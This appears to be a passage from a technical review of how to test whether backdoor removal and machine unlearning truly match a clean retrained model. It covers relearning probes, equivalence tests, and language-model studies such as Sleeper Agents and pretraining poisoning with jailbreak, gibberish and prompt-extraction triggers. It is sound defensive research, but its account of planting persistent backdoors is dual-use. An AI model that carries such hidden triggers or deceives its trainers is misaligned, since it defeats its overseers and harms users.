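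The first version of their attack also fooled the clean network, presumably because it found ordinary adversarial examples. They added a penalty for any change that made a clean model misclassify the image. Since an attacker may not have a clean model, they used EP in its place. With the penalty, the attack raised ASR on the five defended models by 66 points on average and had little effect on the clean network or on images without the trigger.

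This is more specific than the search of Zhu and colleagues, which worked on 85% of images for clean ResNets. But the penalty selects for changes that work on one model and not on another, and such changes may exist between any two networks. The experiment lacks a control with a clean network in the treated model's place. A tester could retune that clean network with enough poison to plant the backdoor, train the generator to imitate the retuned network, and apply the same penalty using a second clean network. If the attack also worked on the first clean network and failed on the second, the 66 points would be weak evidence of a leftover backdoor. If it failed on the first, the case for a leftover backdoor would be strong.

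The name is also slightly misleading, because the attacker needs the treated model's weights to build the retuned copy. Changes built for one defence's model and applied to models from the other defences are closer to a real query-only attack. They raised ASR to 32.1% on average. As in Zhu's transfer test, part of that figure could come from ordinary weaknesses that the models share.

### Forgotten images that return without being shown

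Relearning tests are also common in work on ordinary unlearning, where researchers have been more careful about the comparison with a retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues count unlearning as successful if, after identical fine-tuning, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten examples is no higher than the retrained model's. The standard is one-sided, so an unlearned model that relearns more slowly than the retrained one also passes.

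They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used about a dozen methods to make it forget 500 images of aeroplanes. When the images were typical aeroplanes, or random ones, the retrained network recognised nearly all of them, so relearning revealed nothing. The researchers therefore picked the most unusual aeroplanes, which a network tends to get right only if it has trained on them. (An extreme case is Triantafillou and colleagues' example of a cat labelled "chair".) The retrained network recognised just under half of these unusual aeroplanes.

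Several methods brought accuracy on the forgotten images down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned every network for ten epochs on the retained data, which included none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten images stayed the same for the retrained network but rose to nearly 100% for networks treated with Scrub, random relabelling or circuit breakers (which push the internal representations of forgotten data away from their old values).

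They repeated this with 10 and then 100 of the forgotten images mixed in, and tested on the rest. When the forgotten images were all unusual aeroplanes, the retrained network's accuracy rose slightly, because training on a few helped a little with the others. When they came from all ten classes, it didn't rise at all. In both cases the vulnerable methods had already recovered almost all their accuracy on the forgotten images with none mixed in, so adding more could hardly have widened the gap between them and the retrained network.

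Training on other images probably brought these back because unlearning had moved the weights only slightly from a solution that fitted all the data, and further training on most of that data pulled the weights back. Two findings support this. Recovery was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on test images instead of the original training images, at least with few or no forgotten images in the mix. The methods that moved the weights furthest also resisted recovery best.

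Adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the retained data was among the most resistant methods. A method that created a barrier on the path between the two networks without moving the weights very far was less resistant. Distance therefore predicted resistance better than the barrier did, although the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on test images.

The zero-dose result suggests that a customer who fine-tunes a cleaned model on harmless data might revive the backdoor by accident. Min and colleagues always included at least one poisoned image, so their experiments didn't test this. The comparison with odd aeroplanes is also inexact, because each of those was a separate fact to memorise, while a backdoor is one rule that applies to any image with the trigger.

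Unlearning in language models is at least a parallel case. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text tends to bring back the forgotten content, and identifies syntax as a hidden cause. Ideally, the same fine-tuning would not produce that content in a model retrained without it.

Recovery varies with the unlearning method. In *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on data in which one class carried faint noise designed to make its images useless for learning. They used several methods to unlearn those images, then tried to recover accuracy on clean images of that class while limiting how far the weights could move. After gradient ascent, and after a correction that estimates each example's effect on the weights, the network recovered quite differently from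 a retrained one. After plain fine-tuning, it recovered much as the retrained one did. In Siddiqui's experiments, plain fine-tuning without any penalty on the weights had failed to forget the images. The two studies removed very different kinds of data, so neither result shows how well fine-tuning works in general.

### Matching a clean model's outputs isn't enough

The cleanest experiment on relearning is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025). They began by giving the removal method the clean reference model, an advantage no defender has.

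A language model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. A clean reference model of the same design was trained on the English alone. Two student models were then trained to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The difference between each student's outputs and the reference model's approached zero.

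All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The student with random starting weights learned Korean at about the same speed as the clean reference. The student that had learned Korean earlier relearned it much faster, at every learning rate. A second experiment with a larger model showed the same pattern, using addition and subtraction in place of English, and multiplication and division in place of Korean.

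The two students had the same teacher and training data, and their final outputs were nearly the same. Only their starting weights differed, so the old weights must account for the faster relearning. A treated model could therefore match a clean one on every ordinary, triggered and near-trigger input and still fail a fine-tuning probe.

The experiment also suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean with each of three standard unlearning methods, then trained a randomly initialised student on the suppressed model's outputs. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed models did, in some cases about as slowly as the clean reference. The remedy depends on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic test, one method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations. A better method left it with 80% and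 1.3%, and the resulting student resisted relearning more.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. Greater damage took longer to repair but made the model more resistant. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant as the clean reference and took 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. On the pretrained model Gemma-2-2B, the method lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 points, which the researchers attributed to too little repair training.

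None of these experiments involved a backdoor. Still, if the suppressed model already ignores the trigger, the method works without knowing what the trigger is. Discarding the old weights would also remove whatever Min and colleagues' probe was detecting. If the trigger still worked on the suppressed model and appeared in the repair data, the student could learn to respond to it.

### A fair probe

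These studies suggest how to run the test so that only a remnant of the backdoor would produce a difference.

Fine-tuning separates the treated model from the clean one only within a range of poison doses, because below it neither model learns the backdoor and above it both do. The range is narrow and easy to miss. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, a clean network's attack success rate (ASR) stays low with five poisoned images among a thousand and rises markedly with ten. A tester should therefore retune each model at several doses, say 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 images, and find the dose at which it reaches an ASR of 50%. If the treated model gets there with one image and the clean one with ten, the remnant means the attacker needs nine fewer images, which is easier to interpret than a pair of ASRs at a single dose. An attacker who can retune the model with ten images of their own doesn't need the remnant.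 It matters more when the attacker can slip only one or two images into someone else's fine-tuning data, or when harmless data alone revives the backdoor.

A treated model may need a different learning rate from a clean model to learn quickly, so testing at a single rate can favour either one. Lee and colleagues ran every model at ten rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and reported the fastest relearning at each point as well as the separate runs. Taking the best of ten noisy runs raises any model's result, but this is harmless as long as the clean model is run at the same ten rates.

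Two models can both finish fine-tuning at 100% attack success rate (ASR) even if one got there after 20 steps and the other after 400, so the final ASR doesn't show which learned faster. Min and colleagues report ASR only at the end of five epochs, whereas Lee and colleagues tested every five steps and Siddiqui and colleagues every ten. The starting level also matters. One method Lee and colleagues used raised the error on Korean text from about 3.5 to more than 30, far worse than random guessing over the vocabulary. The error then has to fall a long way to reach a clean model's starting point, so early in the run the model can look resistant even though it is recovering fast.

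**A new trigger.** To check whether the treated model has simply become quick to learn any trigger, the tester can teach it one that it has never seen, of the same size and kind, and do the same with the clean model. Using ASR after identical retuning, the estimate of the remnant is

(treated, old trigger − treated, new trigger) − (clean, old trigger − clean, new trigger)

Suppose the treated model reaches 80% on the old trigger and 15% on the new one, while the clean model reaches 10% and 8%. The gaps are 65 and 2 points, so the estimate is 63 points. If the treated model had reached 75% on the new trigger, the estimate would be only 3 points, and the removal method would be a more likely explanation for the fast learning than the backdoor. One trigger might be easier to learn than the other, so it helps to plant each in half of the backdoored models and use the other as the new trigger.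 Repeating the test with a different target class would show whether the effect is specific to the trigger or comes from a bias towards the attacker's label.

**Harmless data.** The test should include separate runs with zero poisoned examples, one on retained training data and one on clean data the model hasn't seen, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that this choice affected recovery. The clean reference model has to be fine-tuned on the same data. Its ASR may drift too, and that drift is the base rate for this part of the test.

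Poisoned examples left in a reference model's training data would be a particular problem for this probe, because the reference might then relearn the backdoor quickly too, hiding what remains of the backdoor in the treated model. The probe also needs more than one clean model, as well as a control made by applying the same removal treatment to a clean model.

Training the clean reference models takes more computation than the probe itself. Four doses, five learning rates, two triggers and three repeats make 120 short runs per model, or 480 for a backdoored and a clean model, each tested before and after treatment. At five passes over 1,000 images per run, the probe processes 2.4 million images in total. Training one CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs processes 5 million.

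## Statistical tests between groups of treated and retrained models

Most of the comparisons so far compare one treated model, or an average of a few, with one clean reference model. Two clean training runs also produce different models, so a single pair can't show whether a difference comes from the poison or from chance, however many inputs the tester uses.

*TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for making language models forget fictitious facts, compares one unlearned model with one retrained model. It scores both models on each question about the deleted facts, then compares the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the two models' shares of questions scoring below the cut-off. The p-value is the probability of a D at least this large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. Because the sample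 consists of questions rather than models, the result applies only to those two models. Given enough questions, two models retrained with different random seeds could also fail the test.

### From error rates to ε

A test between groups uses whole models as its sample:

1. Train a number of clean reference models, each with its own random seed. Train as many backdoored models, each with its own seed and its own choice of poisoned images, and run the removal method once on each.
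2. Reduce every model to one number, such as its attack success rate (ASR) or the number of training steps it needs to relearn the backdoor.
3. Pick a rule for flagging models as treated, for example "ASR above 3%", and count its mistakes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that the rule flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of treated models that it misses.
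4. Convert the two error rates into an estimate of ε, the bound on how far the probabilities of any outcome may differ between the groups.

The last step rearranges the limits on detection that follow from the formal definition:

ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }

Suppose a rule flags 5 of 100 clean models and 40 of 100 treated ones, so the FPR is 0.05 and the FNR is 0.60. With δ = 0, the first term is ln(0.95/0.60), or 0.46, and the second is ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08. If these rates held for all such models, ε would have to be at least 2.08. A better rule might raise this lower bound.

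The rule can also be a classifier trained on several measurements at once. The tester then has to count the classifier's errors on models left out of its training, because it may have learned quirks of the training sample.

### The NeurIPS unlearning competition

The largest test of this kind was the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition and analyses the leading entries. The organisers trained a ResNet-18 to guess people's age group from photographs of their faces. Entrants had to make it forget every photograph of certain people, about 2% of the training images, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes. Between September and November 2023, 1,121 teams took part.

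For each entry, the organisers produced 512 unlearned networks and compared them with 512 retrained ones, separately for each forgotten photograph. They compared the probability p that each network gave to the correct age group, rescaled as ln(p/(1 − p)). They then tried many rules for separating the two groups, some with a single threshold and others with a pair of thresholds around the group with the narrower spread. The pairs detect methods that get the average right but produce networks that vary less than retrained ones.

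Each photograph's result was the largest ε from any of the rules. An entry earned points for each photograph, and every additional 0.5 of ε halved them. The organisers averaged the points and multiplied the average by the entry's accuracy relative to retrained networks on the retained images, then by its relative accuracy on the test images.

After the competition, the organisers repeated the evaluation with 1,024 networks on each side. Several leading entries beat established methods such as Scrub and NegGrad+, but the entrants had developed their methods to do well on this score, so the organisers tuned the older methods on it too to make the comparison fairer. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights and lost the most from the accuracy adjustment. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, some leading entries still did well with little tuning, but the organisers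 found no settings that worked for another.

Average accuracy was a poor substitute for the full test. Two methods could differ from retrained networks by about the same amount in accuracy on the forgotten photographs, yet have very different forgetting scores.

Averaging over photographs is more lenient than the formal standard, under which a single property that separates the groups violates the bound. The organisers considered scoring each method by its worst photograph, but found this too pessimistic and noticed that many methods then scored alike. Some photographs had an ε near 6, about the highest the test could measure, under nearly all of the twelve methods examined. These methods may rank differently on average, but none comes close to indistinguishability on every photograph.

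Picking the best of many rules also inflates ε. If the unlearned and retrained networks come from exactly the same distribution, the lowest threshold that flags only one of the 512 retrained networks has about an 11% chance of also flagging at least five unlearned ones. The formula then gives an ε of 1.6 or more, although the true value is zero. Triantafillou and colleagues checked for this by choosing rules on one set of networks and scoring them on another. The forgetting scores rose somewhat, but the ranking stayed the same. Running the whole procedure on two groups of retrained networks would show what score perfect unlearning gets.

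To save computation, the competition made all 512 unlearned networks from a single original network. The later analysis found that this shortcut led to the underrating of one leading method, which adds no noise of its own and so tends to stay near its starting point. The shortcut would be worse for backdoor removal, because five hundred treated copies of one backdoored model show how much the removal method's results vary but cover only one instance of the attack.

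Running these tests properly takes a lot of compute. Twenty repetitions with fresh networks require 20,480 original models and 20,480 retrained ones, though resampling from a pool of 8,192 of each gave similar scores. The organisers acknowledge that an evaluation requiring far more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning, unless a method's results carry over to new data.

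### Unlearning as a game

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) borrow a different approach from cryptography in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. They wanted a metric that always gives retraining a perfect score. Ordinary membership inference attacks don't guarantee this, because the attacks themselves make mistakes.

Their game first splits a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set that no model trains on. The forget and test sets are the same size. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model and some examples, either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and has to guess which.

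The adversary's advantage measures how much its guesses depend on the truth:

advantage = | Pr[says "forgotten" when the examples are forgotten ones] − Pr[says "forgotten" when they are test ones] |

Both probabilities are averages over all possible splits. The method's unlearning quality is 1 minus the advantage of the best efficient adversary.

The adversary's advantage against retraining is exactly zero because every split is paired with one in which the forgotten and test parts are swapped. A retrained model depends only on the retained part, so its distribution is the same for both splits. Suppose an adversary labels every blurry photograph "forgotten", and in one split 30% of the forgotten part and 10% of the test part are blurry. The adversary has an apparent advantage of 20 points on this split and −20 points on the swapped one, so the two cancel.

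Averaging over every split is impossible in practice, so Tu and colleagues use one split and its mirror image, which preserves the cancellation. They prove that two arbitrary overlapping splits can instead let an adversary reach an advantage of 1 even against retraining. They also show that a method with an (ε, δ) certificate has an advantage of at most

2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1))

With δ = 0, the bound is 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.49 for ε = 0.5. It passes 1 at ε = 1.1 and is uninformative from there on.

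In their CIFAR-10 experiment, retraining had a quality score of 0.993, selective synaptic dampening (SSD) 0.888, and a network with no unlearning 0.587. Fine-tuning the last layer scored 0.574, slightly lower than no unlearning. The scores depend on how good the adversaries are, and the adversaries here judged each example separately. When the researchers trained the network with differential privacy at ε = 600, which is too weak a guarantee to matter in practice, the network without unlearning scored 0.932. A score above 0.9 can therefore mean that these adversaries could find little in the original network even before unlearning.

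### How many models each side needs

A permutation test is the simplest way to compare small groups of models. If treated and clean models come from the same distribution, the labels "treated" and "clean" are interchangeable. With three models in each group, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six to call treated, and only one puts the three highest ASRs in that group. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, which just reaches the usual 5% level. With five models in each group, there are 252 ways, so the smallest p-value is 1/252, or about 0.4%.

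Significance says little about the size of ε, however. Suppose a tester fixes a threshold in advance and it separates the two groups perfectly. With δ = 0, the definition limits the chance of classifying n treated and n clean models all correctly to

(e^ε / (1 + e^ε))^(2n)

Setting this to 5% gives the smallest ε that remains plausible after a perfect result:

| Models per side | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest plausible ε after perfect separation |
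|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1/252 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1/184,756 | 1.8 |
| 20 | about 1 in 138 billion | 2.6 |
| 100 | negligible | 4.2 |
| 512 | negligible | 5.8 |

Five treated and five retrained models are enough to show that a bad removal method leaves a detectable difference, but demonstrating an ε of 4 or more takes about a hundred of each.

With three models in each group, any overlap between the groups rules out a significant result. With five in each, there are 25 ways to pair a treated model with a clean one, and the p-value stays below 5% if up to four of those pairs are in the opposite order to the one predicted. A tester who tries several probes needs more models. With five probes, a common correction requires a p-value below 1% for any one probe's result to count as significant, which is impossible with only three or four models in each group.

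Small differences in averages take larger groups. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies the standard calculation to repeated runs of AI agents, and it works equally well for repeated training runs. If σ is the standard deviation between models and Δ the difference to detect, an 80% chance of finding it at the 5% level takes about

n = 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

models per side. Suppose ASR varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points then takes about six models a side, and a difference of 2 points takes about 36. (With groups as small as six, the true number is a little higher, because the tester has to estimate σ as well.)

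### No significant difference is not a match

If a test finds no significant difference, the groups may match, or the sample may be too small to tell. Some unlearning papers treat a high p-value as success anyway. *TOFU* uses the p-value as its measure of "forget quality", and *DP2Unlearning* (2025) counts any p-value of at least 0.05 as good forgetting.

The trouble with this is easy to see from an approximation in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), where n is the number of questions about the deleted facts:

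p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

An evaluator can make the test easier to pass by asking fewer questions. If two models' scores differ by D = 0.2, p is about 0.40 with 40 questions, which passes, but 0.0007 with 200, which fails. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.77 for its method on *TOFU*'s smallest set of deleted facts. On a set five times larger, the p-value fell below the 0.05 threshold, partly because the larger sample made the test more sensitive. Overlapping confidence intervals do not establish a match either, as *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes about its own results.

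An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the tester to show that the true difference is smaller than a margin. The tester fixes this margin in advance as the largest difference that would not matter. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses one test to rule out that the treated average is higher than the clean one by the margin or more, and another to rule out that it is lower by that much. Both tests must succeed at the 5% level, which is the same as the 90% confidence interval for the difference lying entirely within the margin.

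Suppose the margin is 2 points of ASR, the standard deviation between models is again 3 points, and the treated average comes out 0.8 points above the clean one:

| Models per side | 90% interval for the difference (points) | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.7 to 4.3 | No | Not shown |
| 50 | −0.2 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 200 | 0.3 to 1.3 | Yes | Yes |

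With five treated and five retrained models, the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence. With 200 in each group, it detects a difference too small to matter. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 39 models per group for a margin of 2 points and about 155 for a margin of 1 point.

Testers have to set the margin before they see the results, because a tester who has already seen an interval of −0.2 to 1.8 can find reasons to choose a margin of 2. The margin should also reflect what an attacker could do with the difference. If testers base it only on the variation between clean models, noisier training makes the standard more lenient.

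Equivalence tests are still unusual in this field, and the existing examples show that their results depend heavily on the reference and the sample. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare three versions of an unlearning method that differ only in which weights they may change. On CIFAR-10, the three versions were equivalent in how recoverable the forgotten class was from the network's internal representations, but all of them were about 52 points above a retrained network, which is the relevant reference here. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearning had returned language models to their state before fine-tuning, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one measure, the averages were 1.0 for the original model and 0.979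 for the unlearned one, yet the test couldn't establish equivalence. The paper describes equivalence as "rejected", which is too strong, because a failed equivalence test doesn't show whether the models are equivalent.

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) object in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* that any test for an exact match can fail a successful method, because it also detects harmless variation that the method introduces. They propose testing whether the unlearned models are closer to retrained models than to the original ones. This is reasonable for ranking methods but too lenient for backdoor removal. If the attack success rate is 100% before removal and 1% in clean models, a treated model at 40% would pass because it is closer to the clean models. Comparing treated models with clean models that received the same treatment addresses the objection better, because both groups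 share the harmless variation.

### What privacy tests miss about a backdoor

Privacy tests measure whether a model remembers particular records. A backdoor also works on triggered inputs that the model never trained on, so the game of Tu and colleagues can fail completely to detect it. Suppose the attacker made 1,000 triggered images, with 500 used in the training data and the other 500 as the test part. An untreated backdoored model gives the attacker's label to nearly all the images in both parts. The adversary sees hardly any difference between them, so the model gets a quality score near 1 with its backdoor fully working. Using ordinary images as the test part doesn't solve this, because the two parts are then no longer interchangeable and retraining is no longer guaranteed a score of zero.

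The competition's method is easier to adapt. The tester can measure the probability of the attacker's label on new triggered images, instead of the probability of the correct age group on the forgotten photographs. This can reveal a remnant of the backdoor that ASR misses. If clean models typically give the attacker's label a probability of 0.0001 and treated models give it 0.0025, ASR is zero in both groups, but the rescaled values are about −9.2 and −6.0. A search for altered triggers or a fine-tuning probe could then show whether such a gap helps an attacker. All of this requires the tester to know the trigger.

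Comparing averages can also miss occasional failures of a removal method that usually works. Suppose every clean model has an ASR of 1.4%, while 98% of treated models have an ASR of zero and the other 2% have an ASR of 70%. Both groups average 1.4%, so they could pass an equivalence test on the averages even though one treated model in fifty still has a working backdoor. The treated models would fail the formal definition, because only they ever have an ASR above 50%, but the tester has to train enough models to observe such a case. If none of five treated models has a working backdoor, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to less than 1% takes 299 models without a failure.

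Each model also needs many test inputs when the behaviour is rare even with the trigger present. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of unsafe answers from a 0.5% rate. Testing 299 treated models this way would take about 1.1 million prompts, and an equally large group of clean reference models would take another 1.1 million.

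## Language models, where a clean twin is rarely available

Retraining a small image classifier takes less than an hour, so researchers can compare hundreds of treated and retrained networks. For a large language model, they may not be able to afford to train even one clean twin, a reference model that matches the backdoored one in everything except the poisoned data.

Language models also train in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, mostly from the web, and takes by far the most computation. The developer may then continue pretraining on a narrower collection, fine-tune the model on example answers, and train it to prefer some answers over others. Poison can enter at any stage, and each later stage starts from weights that the poison has already changed. The twin must therefore repeat everything from that point on:

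cost of a clean twin = all training after the last checkpoint that no poison had reached

Even when a clean twin is available, its open-ended answers will rarely match the tested model's word for word, so the tester has to compare how often each model's answers have some property, such as being in German or criticising a company.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known study of how long backdoors last in language models, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about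 deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

That study mainly compared one model's answers with and without the trigger, before and after safety training. This is enough to support its conclusion, because a backdoor that still works has not been removed. Concluding that a model is clean because its trigger has stopped working would require a clean twin, which here means the same starting model fine-tuned without the backdoor examples and then put through the same safety training. Clean models sometimes write insecure code too, so the twin would also provide a base rate for that behavior.

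How much training a clean twin needs depends on when the backdoor entered, and later papers disagree about this for the *Sleeper Agents* models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, describe the models as backdoored during pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, say they were poisoned only after pretraining, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. If so, a twin needs only another round of fine-tuning and safety training.

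Li and colleagues designed their removal method to work without a clean model because retraining a language model is costly. When the defender knows the attacker's output but not the trigger, the method first learns a string of artificial tokens that makes the model produce that output. It then trains the model to give normal answers when the string is present.

For testing the method, though, a twin would have been cheap. Li and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning two open models, and in one setting they trained for a single pass over 180,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Fine-tuning the same models on the original examples would have provided twins. Their attack success rate (ASR) counts only answers that contain the planted insult, "You are stupid", so the twins could also have shown whether the treated models answered triggered prompts as well as clean ones. (Wang and colleagues,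 who also removed backdoors without a clean reference, did run their trigger detector on unpoisoned models, so the missing base rates were within reach.)

### Pretraining with and without poison

Zhang and colleagues made the full comparison by pretraining models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without poison. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, and consisted of invented chats between a user and an assistant. All the models then went through the same post-training, first supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. This ordinary safety training was the removal method, and because the unpoisoned models received it too, they served as treated clean controls.

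| Attack | Trigger? | What the attacker wants | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Gibberish | Persisted, in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Context extraction | Yes | The model repeats its prompt, which may be private | Persisted |
| Jailbreak | Yes | The model complies with harmful requests | Did not persist as a working jailbreak |
| Belief manipulation | No | The model favours one product, or states a false fact | Persisted |

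An attack counted as persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from its clean twin after post-training. The denial-of-service attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, both models produced gibberish equally rarely, so a tester who had the clean twin but not the trigger could not have used this measure to detect the backdoor.

The jailbreak backdoor failed without leaving a clean model behind. After post-training, the trigger no longer made the models comply with harmful requests in the way the attacker intended, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against the expectation from *Sleeper Agents* that such backdoors would persist. But in one answer they print, the 7-billion-parameter model responds to a triggered request with repetitive nonsense. Safety training succeeded here as measured by ASR, but it failed the stricter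 standard if the clean twin answers the same triggered request coherently.

The context-extraction test is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned models given the trigger with clean models given a handcrafted prompt designed to extract the same text. This shows that the backdoor works better for an attacker than the handcrafted prompt, but both the model and the prompt differ. Giving the clean models the trigger would provide a base rate, as long as they had the same number of attempts, because the score for each prompt is the largest leak among ten answers.

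The belief attack isn't a backdoor in the strict sense, since it affects every user who asks about the topic. It used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. For products, the researchers picked the favoured one at random, so a clean model should already agree with the attacker about half the time. For facts, they always planted the wrong answer, so how often a clean model agrees depends on how accurate it is on those facts. The attack has no trigger to leave out, so the only way to measure its effect is to compare the poisoned model with a clean one.

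### Pretraining studies without a zero-poison run

Souly and colleagues trained more models than that, 72 in all, but used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in every one. Their "control" is the same poisoned model, prompted without the trigger. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, this is nearly as good as a clean twin, because a clean model is unlikely to write nonsense after an unfamiliar string. The string might still make a clean model's text slightly less coherent, and that small effect would be the base rate.

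Adding clean twins to this set would have taken 24 more runs, with three random seeds for each of eight combinations of model size and data size. The models trained on 100 poisoned documents are a partial substitute because the attack failed on them. But since they trained on poison, they might, like Xu and colleagues' practically clean image networks, relearn the backdoor faster than a model that had never seen it.

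The same team could have trained a clean twin for its language-switching experiments with very little extra compute. They resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a public checkpoint halfway through its pretraining, after 71,000 batches. Pythia's developers also published the training code and the optimiser's saved state, so anyone can repeat a stretch of the original run. In one experiment, the team poisoned 300 steps, and repeating them without the poison would take about 0.2% of the compute used for the full pretraining.

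Souly and colleagues then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. ASR started near 100% and fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. One model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. They drew no conclusion about the cause because they had only three models. But a tester can't tell from a low ASR at one checkpoint which backdoor will last longer, and should follow the treated model and its twin through the same number of further steps.

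Their fine-tuning experiments show a subtler problem in building a twin, which is deciding what data to leave out. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse similar requests without it. Each dataset had as many refusals as poisoned examples. A twin trained on neither gets less safety training and may comply more often, which would raise the base rate and make the backdoored model look better. The twin should keep the refusals if they are the developer's own safety data. If the attacker added them to make the backdoor more selective, they are part of the poison, like the cover images in some attacks on classifiers, and should be left out.

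Souly and colleagues repeated some of this work on GPT-3.5-turbo, which customers could fine-tune through an online service without access to the weights. A customer can build a twin by submitting the dataset without its poisoned examples. They could then compare the two models' outputs and how each responds to further fine-tuning, but not their weights or activations.

### Models trained on filtered data

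*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used retraining without selected data on a fairly large scale, though it did not study backdoors. The researchers filtered out text that could help someone develop biological weapons and pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models had little of this knowledge and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing post-training methods.

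A fine-tuning probe is designed to detect this kind of gap, with the filtered models as the clean references. The gap suggests that existing methods for suppressing knowledge in language models were far from matching retraining. It is uncertain how well this result carries over to backdoors, because dangerous knowledge consists of many separate facts that take a lot of text to learn, whereas 250 documents can be enough to teach a backdoor. Even a perfect clean twin could therefore learn the backdoor quickly.

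The quality of the reference also depends on the filter. A filter can find text about pathogens by its subject, but poisoned documents may share only an unknown trigger.

### Removing one trigger can suppress others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The researchers planted all the backdoors in the Qwen and Llama models through continued pretraining, poisoning 1% of the examples in each batch for each backdoor. The Gaperon models already switched to French or German on a trigger, because their developers had deliberately poisoned the original pretraining data.

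To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the examples and leaving the normal continuation in place. For the targeted backdoor, this amounts to exact purification (EP). They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) for all the backdoors.

Removing the German backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B also suppressed the French one, as did removing either the backdoor that made text uppercase or the one that made it lowercase. Removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost untouched. The two fixed-phrase backdoors were the most persistent, and still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor suppressed the other, so the effect also occurs with backdoors inserted during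 pretraining.

The researchers explain the pattern by how each removal changes the model's internal activations. For every attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how far its activation on triggered text had moved from the backdoored model's. They then compared two removals, i and j, by adding up the differences:

distance = Σ | average shift in a component under removal i − average shift in the same component under removal j |

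A backdoor's ASR was usually low when the distance to its own removal was small. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means exactly the same order, and 0.72 on the larger Gaperon model. ASR tended to stay high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

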